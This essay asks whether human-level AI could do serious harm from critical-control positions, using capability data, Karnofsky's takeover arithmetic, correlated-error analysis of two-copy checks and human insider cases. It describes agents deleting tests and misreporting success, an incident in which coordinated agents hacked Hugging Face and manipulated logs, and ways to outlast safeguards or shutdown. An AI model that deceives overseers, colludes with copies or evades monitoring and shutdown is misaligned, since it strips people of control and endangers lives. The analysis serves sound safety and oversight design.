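# Could a human-level AI that is not superintelligent do serious harm?

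## What is a human-level AI, and do such systems exist?

A human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, though it is better at some tasks and worse at others. The most dramatic warnings about AI concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. A human-level AI could not outthink everybody, but a person of ordinary ability can kill a great many people if they control something like an airliner, and people could give an AI that kind of control. Suppose they put it in charge of a power grid, a hospital's ventilators or a weapon. What could it do if it turned against the people relying on it?

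### The terms

A human-level AI would draft a contract or debug software about as well as a capable colleague. A superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in nearly everything as a good chess program is ahead of the best human players, who no longer have a realistic chance of beating it. The online essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* cautions that "human-level" is not one thing, since advanced systems will probably be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A reader commenting under the essay added that performance varies hugely even within the top one per cent of humanity. The sensible yardstick is a skilled person doing their own job, which is a higher bar than the average person and a much lower one than a Nobel laureate.

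Most people know AI as a chatbot, which answers and then stops. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions. If someone asks for the cheapest way to Lisbon, a chatbot lists some flights, while an agent with access to a credit card can compare the fares, buy the ticket and put the trip in the calendar. A chatbot's bad answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own bad answer without waiting for a person.

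A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. Nobody wanted the tests deleted or meant any harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use intention to distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI to cause harm and the AI may work exactly as designed.

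If the same agent then reports that every test passes, and leaves out how, it has moved on to deception. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because this serves the deceiver's aim, whether through false statements, omissions or faked signals, so an honest mistake does not count. Grey and Segerie look for a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. This test is more precise in principle but harder to apply, because someone has to interpret the representations first. People who observe only the model's behavior can see only that a report was false and whose aim it served.

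### What systems can do in late 2026

The best-known measure for agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. The leading models then had a time horizon of about an hour, which was doubling roughly every seven months.

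By November 2026 the pace had picked up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. But agents still fail about half the time on tasks at the limit of their horizon, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a person running a ventilator.

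The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the finding of fast growth holds, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size carried over to the newer tasks, the true figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

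A bigger doubt is whether AI models can do work that has no checkable answers, as much real work doesn't. Models are better suited to checkable tasks, partly because developers can train them on such tasks automatically. METR also tested models on tasks that rely heavily on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index. METR (2026) similarly judged Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial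 step up on checkable tasks but probably unable to automate AI research fully.

AI companies' figures on their staff's use of agents fit this picture. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI said that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, the agents have even odds of finishing research tasks that take people perhaps two or three hours, far less than 27 hours.

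Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on jobs of about twelve minutes. They probably overstate the gap, because some of the jobs that researchers delegate may be impossible, an objection that Naam takes up. If more than one job in five were impossible, even a flawless agent would fall short of 80%. The 46% figure is less sensitive to impossible jobs, and it already shows that scores on tidy tasks overstate the models' abilities.

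### Uneven ability

In 2026 AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that a computer could check. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Yet AI models still make mistakes on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

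On a single try, the top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under a stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly four times out of four. The top five averaged 85.8% under that rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0%.

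The drop occurs because small error rates compound. The researchers drew six answers to each question. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% on a single try. Only five of the fifteen ways to pick four of those answers avoid the wrong one, so the same model has a one in three chance of being right four times in a row. The second measure is more relevant to a controller that makes thousands of decisions a day, because it has to be right repeatedly.

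Human raters, working alone without tools, got 90.8% of the final set's basic questions right, so the best models beat a single person on a first attempt. Question selection affects both sides of this comparison, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly and at least one model had gotten wrong. They also did not give people the sixteen-answer test. The exam helps identify the models' weaknesses but provides little evidence of how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

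Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The models did worst on visual questions and best on logic and arithmetic, the reverse of the human raters. Increasing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon raised its sixteen-answer score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only three on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

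Two smaller findings matter more than the overall scores for anyone considering putting an AI in charge of equipment. First, models from different companies often fail on the same question, so a second model used to check the first may make the same mistake. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Second, in 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the detail that the question had changed, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The models' weakness with images offers little protection against a hostile system, because much of the information in a control room is numbers and text. On text-only questions, the top nine models passed 83% to 97% of families.

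Human-level AI exists in part. Current systems match or surpass skilled people on mathematics, coding and long projects with checkable results. They fall short on open-ended judgement and consistency, and no system yet does most of a skilled professional's job to the standard an employer would demand. METR's *June 2026 progress report* lists strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to model adversaries among the things at which agents inside AI companies were significantly weaker, which bears directly on how dangerous they are. But that finding draws on agents from early 2026, and by METR's current estimate the time horizon has doubled at least twice since then. A system can also be dangerous without every human ability, if it has the ones that a particular harm requires.

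### Control of things on which lives depend

Critical control is the power to act on a system whose failure can kill or injure many people. How much an AI could do with it depends on three questions:

- What may the AI do without anyone's approval?
- Do people see the plant or the patient only through the AI?
- How large is the time margin, meaning the time between a harmful action and irreversible harm, compared with the time people need to notice and respond?

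In an office tower, software might monitor the smoke detectors while a guard in the lobby watches its screen. In a cautious set-up, the software can only flag a detector as faulty, and the guard decides whether to switch it off. But tenants hate false alarms, so the building's manager may let the software silence detectors by itself, and it can then do harm without any human involvement.

The guard's options then depend on what else the guard can see. If the screen is the only view of the upper floors, the guard can't tell whether the floors are safe or the software is hiding a fire. Cameras on a separate circuit would give the guard a second view. A handle on the wall that rings the bells directly lets the people upstairs raise the alarm without relying on the software.

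In a hypothetical fire, smoke blocks the stairs after twelve minutes. With a working alarm, people notice the fire after one minute and need eight more to get out, which leaves a margin of three minutes. If the software stays silent until somebody smells smoke, people take seven minutes to notice and fifteen in total to get out, so the last of them reach the stairs too late. The fire is the same, but the deception removes the margin by delaying people's response. If the software had instead hidden a damp patch in the basement, the owner would have lost only some plaster, because people would have had months to find it.

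### Ability, motive and opportunity

Whether a human-level AI would do serious harm from such a position depends on its ability, motive and opportunity. Ability is what the system can do, including how well it can mislead the people around it. Motive is whether it would act against them. A system that could black out a city but has no goal that a blackout would serve is dangerous only through error or misuse. Opportunity is what people let it access and how long it could act before they stopped it. We can infer little about one of these from evidence about another. For example, a high score in mathematics does not show that a model has goals, and a model with bad goals cannot cause a blackout if it has no access to the grid's controls.

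*How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no human has taken over the world. Part of its answer is that most people do not want to, or find the effort exhausting and the risk too great. It adds that individuals are fragile and that rivals seize any opening. The essay concludes that AI is already dangerous at human level, because individual humans can be dangerous and because software has advantages of its own, such as the ability to copy itself.

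That argument needs two adjustments before it applies to a grid or a hospital. First, it assumes an AI that single-mindedly maximises some goal, but whether real systems have such a motive is a matter of evidence. Second, many of the obstacles it lists apply to gaining power in competition with everybody else. According to the essay, a human-level AI's prospects would probably depend mostly on how much of the outside world it could reach. Owners who put an AI in charge of a control room give it that reach from the first day.

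## What does being a machine add to human-level ability?

A human control room operator works one shift a day, knows one trade well and can be in only one place at a time. An AI of equal skill could do the job around the clock, and in a thousand control rooms at once. It would also have handicaps that no employee has, such as running on computers that somebody else owns.

### Copying, speed, attention and knowledge

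Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but running it is cheap by comparison. Once the model is trained, running a second copy takes only some spare chips, without the years of training that each new human engineer needs.

Each copy can also produce text faster than a person thinks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Forkast describes a 2026 hardware benchmark in which each agent runs at 20 to 180 tokens a second, about 2 to 22 times the human pace.

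Much of that speed advantage disappears on long jobs, because models use more tokens than people do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, while a person thinks through only about 30,000 tokens in that time. At the benchmark's top speed, the model would finish the task in nine to 90 minutes. At the lowest speed, it would be slower than the person across that whole range. Speed matters most when there is already little time to respond. An agent that needs 200 tokens to choose its next action takes ten seconds even at the lowest speed, and a human operator may still be reading the alarm by then.

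A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as four people. Because it is always on, it could also wait months for a night when the experienced supervisor is away, while a human saboteur has to act during their own shift. It is less clear whether an agent could follow a plan for that long, since agents still fail most on long tasks.

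A single model also has knowledge from many professions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombia's legal system, and the best got 90.5% right. I doubt many people trained in another field, such as power engineering, would score close to that.

People conspiring against a plant might need one person who understands the equipment, another who handles the paperwork and a third who can write a convincing excuse to the regulator, and any of them might reveal the plan. A single model could supply all of that knowledge.

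### Copies as a team

Copies of an AI can start working together more easily than people can. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can begin with identical weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and can share code and records without years of education. Developers also have a commercial reason to improve how copies work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks split into parts that need little shared context.

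Agents have already organised themselves without permission. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board before breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026).

Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different aims. Two copies may work for rival firms under opposite instructions, and an aim such as "keep this copy running" means a different goal for each copy. But all copies share whatever their training instilled, including any misaligned aim that the developer failed to notice.

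Large teams of AI agents also run into limits. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from extra agents on tasks that split into parallel parts, but diminishing returns or even losses on tasks that must be done in sequence. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly add speed and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Trammell adds that copies have the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein with one Bohr. These limits make sudden scientific breakthroughs somewhat less of a worry, but they do less to restrain harmful work that is tedious and easy to divide, such as looking for one unlocked door among thousands.

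### The handicaps of software

Each copy of an AI needs chips, and someone owns the buildings that house them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The most efficient system in the benchmark that Forkast describes runs 91,507 agents per megawatt at the lowest speed, so a million agents would draw about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as nine thousand American homes. That is a small load for a data centre, but someone is still billed for the electricity. The owner can also cut the power, if they know there is a reason to and can manage without the system.

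Software also leaves records. Unlike a human saboteur, an agent often writes down its reasoning as text that the developer can keep. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had the records of 1,206 agents. According to the explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident*, about 700 of those agents showed signs of taking part, and METR found no evidence that any agent had tried to warn a human. Such records protect people only if somebody reads them in time and the agent can't alter them. In this case, the investigators read them after the break-in, and the site lists manipulating logs among the agents' activities.

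Copying helps the developer as well. An AI developer can put a thousand copies of a model in charge of simulated power stations and count the acts of sabotage, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The developer can then repair or withdraw every copy at once. The test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way when the power station is real.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

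Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower humanity, because they could come to outnumber it. He sets aside the question of motive and considers who would win if AIs around the world coordinated against people.

The argument starts from the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will have an enormous amount of computing power, and can then use it to run copies:

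copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy would use about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and improve their own efficiency, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly raise their number into the billions.

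Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with biology, but Karnofsky's footnotes show that both differ from its central estimates. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in the central estimate. Changing only that figure to the central estimate would cut the number of copies to 32 million. His training figure is about ten times the computation that the report expected to be available in 2036, the year in which the essay sets its example. Karnofsky replies, correctly, that the report's full set of central assumptions would give more copies, but later. Oddly, in this calculation, the more computation human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards.

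Hardware in 2025 was far below this scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could devote about 10²⁵ operations a day to running its models. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about 270 years. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one copy, OpenAI could run 1.2 million copies.

Models turned out to need less computation than the 10¹⁴ operations a second that Karnofsky assumed. GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a copy working at the human pace of eight tokens a second would use about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, 20 to 120 times fewer. Epoch AI allowed for the extra tokens that models use on each task and arrived at a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that the models can do.

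More recent estimates are much higher. Memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that if these agents never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Owners can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power, though this forecast was for superintelligent copies.

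Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions therefore looks reasonable as a worldwide total, but not for one developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. At that share, the three companies would have about 7 to 51 million of the agents between them. None of these agents can yet do everything a skilled employee does.

### Coordination, geopolitics and shutdown

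The argument depends mostly on the premise that AIs would coordinate. Many companies and governments will have AIs, so one group's systems might hold another's in check. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable objection to many horror stories, but replies that a balance of power does not help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and work together. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with people's. The AIs could communicate by email.

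This reply answers the objection only if AIs with rival owners would side with one another. The Hugging Face break-in makes it easy to believe that one company's agents would coordinate, but it provides little evidence about agents from competing companies. Developers can also try to prevent coordination between agents. Kovacs reports that OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

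The essay barely covers rivalry between states. A government that saw a competitor about to gain hundreds of millions of artificial workers would probably try to block its chip supplies, steal the model or sabotage the data centres, so the first developer might never get to run those workers for a year without interference. But the same rivalry could make a takeover easier, because governments might move AI development to secret, fortified sites with their own power supplies. Such a site could serve as the "headquarters" that Karnofsky's scenario requires, where AIs can operate safe from shutdown. Karnofsky's closest reply is again that the total strength of AIs against humans is what matters, but that does not settle how states would behave before the AIs turned against anyone.

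Karnofsky agrees that people could also hinder hostile AIs by switching off servers, but expects the AIs to find ways round this. They might recruit human allies to rent servers, or appear to do their normal work while using a company's machines for something else. Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger either, because a single escaped copy could rent unused computing power and multiply. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

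These are sketches of what might happen, and the essay's appendix on shutdown is labeled speculative. The argument establishes that defeating humanity does not logically require superior intelligence. It does not show that such a defeat is likely, because that depends heavily on the copies sharing hostile aims and on their owners failing to notice them. Harming a single hospital or power station would take far fewer copies.

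### Many attempts

Software can easily repeat an attempt hundreds of times, which few people would do. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard each time it tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that 300 of them all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the AI has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

A weak defense can be good enough if people are likely to detect attempts to break it. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance that people catch the AI and stop it. The AI then succeeds before it is caught only 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of the time, and it takes about nine tries on average for one or the other to happen. If people catch only 1% of tries, the AI's chance of succeeding first rises to 50%. If they catch 0.1%, it rises to about 91%.

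The alarm has to stop every copy, though. If 300 copies each try once and the guards switch off only the ones they catch, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 95%. Similarity between the copies can help the defenders, because identical copies may all fail in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that a safeguard has a flaw every copy can exploit, 300 identical tries are no more likely to produce a success than one.

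### Shared failures and the two-person rule

Some organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, so that one mistaken or malicious person cannot carry it out alone. Suppose each checker misses 5% of dangerous orders. If their errors are independent, both miss the same order 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the checkers are two copies of one model that always fail together, both miss it 5% of the time, the same rate as a single checker.

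Most real pairs fall in between. With a modest correlation of 0.12 between their errors, two such checkers would both miss about 0.8% of dangerous orders, more than three times the rate if their errors were independent. Adding more checkers does not solve the problem. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which each sample from a model fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation is again 0.12. Under a simple model of shared errors, a majority vote fails about 0.7% of the time, however many samples are used. Other patterns of error with the same correlation could leave a failure rate of up to 3.1%.

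Copies of a better model can make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well language models infer what their teammates in cooperative tasks know or intend. The error rate was 32% for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers running the same model all misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the stronger model's errors had been independent, it would have been 0.15%. So when a given copy of the weaker model was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time, compared with about four times in five for the stronger model.

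Buying the second checker from another company gives limited protection, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In the Colombian law test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

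People have this weakness too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from different AI models by majority vote, they got less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A vote also needs a component to combine the answers, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure rate below that component's own.

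A plant where one copy proposes an action and another approves it therefore has something close to a one-person rule. This arrangement may even look safer than a real two-person rule. Two independent checkers who each miss 5% of dangerous orders would disagree on 9.5% of them, and each disagreement would alert the staff. Copies that fail together never disagree, and a manager could easily mistake the lack of disagreement for reliability.

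The difference between two people and two copies of a model is larger when malice is involved. A corrupt officer has to recruit a partner and risks being reported by an honest colleague. If training has given a model a hidden aim, the second copy probably has the same aim and doesn't need to be recruited. If an outsider finds a message that fools one copy, the same message will probably fool the other.

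Using a human as the second checker restores some independence, because people and models tend to make different mistakes, as they did on *Humanity's First Exam*. But the person needs a way to observe the plant that doesn't rely on the AI.

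## What harm have deceptive people done from positions of trust?

Organisations require a second person to be present partly because trusted people have sometimes done terrible things when left alone. An insider is someone who does harm by using access that an organisation gave them. Insiders are the best evidence of what an ordinary mind can do from a position of control. The four cases here, which official inquiries and court records document in detail, stand out for the harm they caused. They don't show how often trusted people betray trust, because there is no inquiry when a trusted person does no harm.

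### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. When the captain left the cockpit, the 27-year-old co-pilot waited about half a minute and then set the autopilot to descend towards the ground. He kept the door locked and did not answer anyone. Ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone.

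The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, shows that people noticed quickly. An air traffic controller asked about the aircraft's altitude within three minutes of the start of the descent, and somebody asked to enter the cockpit less than a minute later. Six and a half minutes then remained before the crash, but nobody outside the cockpit could stop the descent. Controllers could only call on the radio, the cockpit door was built to withstand gunfire, and a French fighter jet did not take off until seven minutes after the crash.

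The Germanwings co-pilot had been deceiving his employer for months. He had recovered from severe depression in 2009, and his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. From December 2014 he had new symptoms and saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. He hid some of his sick notes from the airline and didn't tell any aviation doctor about his symptoms. His own doctors didn't alert any authority. German law allows up to a year in prison for breaching a patient's confidence, and its exception for imminent danger is vaguely worded. The pilots who flew with him reported no concerns.

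Another warning came on the morning of the crash, during the outbound flight. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot several times selected the same minimum altitude he would use later, which the BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display this information.

### Harold Shipman

Shipman was a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes him as adored by his patients. The public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith found that he killed at least 215 of them over 24 years, or about nine a year. After also examining his early career, the inquiry raised its estimate to about 250, according to the Health Foundation, a British health charity. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) opens by quoting the judge who sentenced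 him, who called the deaths "disguised as the caring attention of a good doctor".

Shipman controlled both his patients' treatment and the explanation of their deaths. A doctor could usually certify a patient's death as natural, in which case no coroner examined it. Cremation required a second doctor's signature, but that doctor relied heavily on what Shipman had told them. The Shipman Inquiry later concluded that death registration, cremation certification and the coroners had all failed to deter or detect him.

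In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, raised the alarm about how many of Harold Shipman's patients were dying. The police found no substance in her concerns and closed their investigation on 17 April. Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest, according to the inquiry's *Second Report*. He might have gone on for years if he had not tried to steal the estate of the last of them, Kathleen Grundy. Her daughter, a solicitor, realised that the will leaving it to him was a forgery.

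### The Maroochy Shire sewage attack

In 2000 a former employee of Hunter Watertech, a contractor on the sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, took revenge on the company. *Insider Threat* (2025) describes how he used stolen equipment and his knowledge of the system to interfere with it for three months, releasing 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The sewage reached parks, rivers and a hotel, and harmed marine life, according to *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattacks. No deaths were reported.

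He deceived both the system and the people who relied on it. The system did not distinguish his commands from legitimate ones, and staff at first suspected faults in the new equipment. He also temporarily shut an investigator out of the network, who then could not see the state of the system or control it. Police caught him when they found control equipment in his car during a traffic stop. The case-study site Forensic Legibility points out that no monitoring inside the system had identified him.

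Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) classes this as an insider attack, but it's a borderline case because the man no longer had permission to use the system. He still had his knowledge, which an employer can't take back. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe him more cautiously as a knowledgeable person making a targeted attack.

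### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, worked mostly on Soviet counterintelligence and began selling secrets to Moscow in 1979. He spied in three separate periods over more than 20 years. He betrayed dozens of human sources and handed over thousands of pages of classified documents, including American strategies for nuclear war. His spying contributed to the execution of at least three sources, although the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had already betrayed two of them.

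The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), describes Robert Hanssen, who spied for the KGB, as a mediocre agent who was often reckless as a spy. He deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only if somebody had already alleged wrongdoing.

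When he did need a lie, a simple one was enough. After breaking into colleagues' computers, he reported the break-in himself and said he had done it to show that security was poor. When technicians found password-cracking software on his machine, he told the security manager that he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Neither incident reduced his access.

Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but a supervisor dismissed the report. The FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, partly because it was reluctant to suspect its own employees. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after receiving information from outside the bureau, and arrested him two months before he was due to retire.

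### What decided the scale of the harm

Each man's access limited the harm he could do. The co-pilot had fewer than a thousand hours of flying experience, but he had sole control of an airliner for ten minutes. Hanssen spent part of his career in a budget office, where the job of justifying spending to Congress gave him sensitive information from across the FBI's intelligence division. The man in Queensland probably had more technical skill than either of them needed, but he could do less harm because the system he controlled handled sewage.

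The insiders could continue doing harm for as long as people trusted them, and their positions gave them influence over the evidence against them. Shipman certified his victims' deaths, Hanssen could read files on the search for the mole, and the co-pilot was responsible for reporting his own illness. An AI that runs a plant and also writes the plant's status reports would have much the same influence.

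The cases differed in how much time people had to respond. On the Germanwings flight, people noticed the danger in time but could not stop it. There was almost no time to save any one of Shipman's patients, but somebody could have investigated the earlier killings, and faster detection would have saved most of the victims. The sewage spills left time to clean up, and a slow response did far less harm than in the other two cases.

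The main thing the four had in common was that no check on them worked without their cooperation. Aviation medical standards allow a yearly risk of roughly 1% that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA argues that this reasoning fails for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to crash on purpose, and that the limit for those should be at least a hundred times stricter, at 0.01%. It concedes that this may be difficult to reach.

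Safety figures based on random failures can badly understate the danger from a person or an AI that chooses when to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the captain is out of the cockpit for 2% of a flight. A co-pilot who faints at a random moment has a one in 50 chance of being alone, but one who wants to crash the plane can wait until the captain leaves and be alone every time. The captain is therefore 50 times as likely to be absent in an attack as in an accident.

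### What the institutions changed

Regulators required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that the threat would come from the cabin. In 2012, a disturbed JetBlue captain walked out of the cockpit, and passengers restrained him as he tried to get back in. In the Germanwings crash three years later, the dangerous pilot was inside the locked cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," but it recommended no change to the doors because it considered hijackers the greater danger.

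Airlines changed their staffing instead. American rules already required a second crew member in the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reported that Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, at first saw no reason to do the same, but reversed its position within a day. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times.

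EASA surveyed the industry about the two-person cockpit rule and published a *Summary of survey results* (2016). Pilots made up 86% of respondents, so EASA built a smaller, weighted sample of 268 answers. In that sample, 165 respondents did not consider the measures effective and appropriate, and 81 did. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security, because the rule lets another person into the cockpit. They also complained of workload and distraction. EASA then let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks. In 2017 three Lufthansa group airlines dropped it, saying that it did not improve safety and introduced new risks, according to *SWISS, Austrian and Lufthansa abolish two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule* (2017).

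In May 2026 EASA changed course again with *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), which reinstates the recommendation but lets airlines opt out if they show that other measures are equally safe. Drawing on years of experience from countries where the rule is mandatory, such as the United States, China and Japan, EASA judged that the rule's risks did not outweigh the risk of a crew member being locked out. I find this more persuasive than the survey, which mostly collected opinions. But EASA's main concern this time was a lone pilot falling ill. Deliberate crashes are too rare for anyone to measure whether the rule prevents them, and it can't prevent all of them. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people.

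The FBI began checking its staff instead of trusting them, and the number of people subject to random or periodic lie-detector tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. Yet Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst whom the FBI hired in 2004 after he passed a lie-detector test, downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines and sent them to current and former officials there. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), also by the inspector general, describes how a colleague saw a suspicious search on Aragoncillo's screen and reported it, with the Hanssen case in mind. The security officer doubted that there was a problem, reasoning that a spy was unlikely to work at a screen that faced the room.

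So the reform changed the colleague's behavior but not the security officer's. The inspector general did find considerable progress on computer security. Ten years later, the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Insider Threat Program* (2017) still recommended a full inventory of the FBI's classified systems and monitoring of user activity on all of them.

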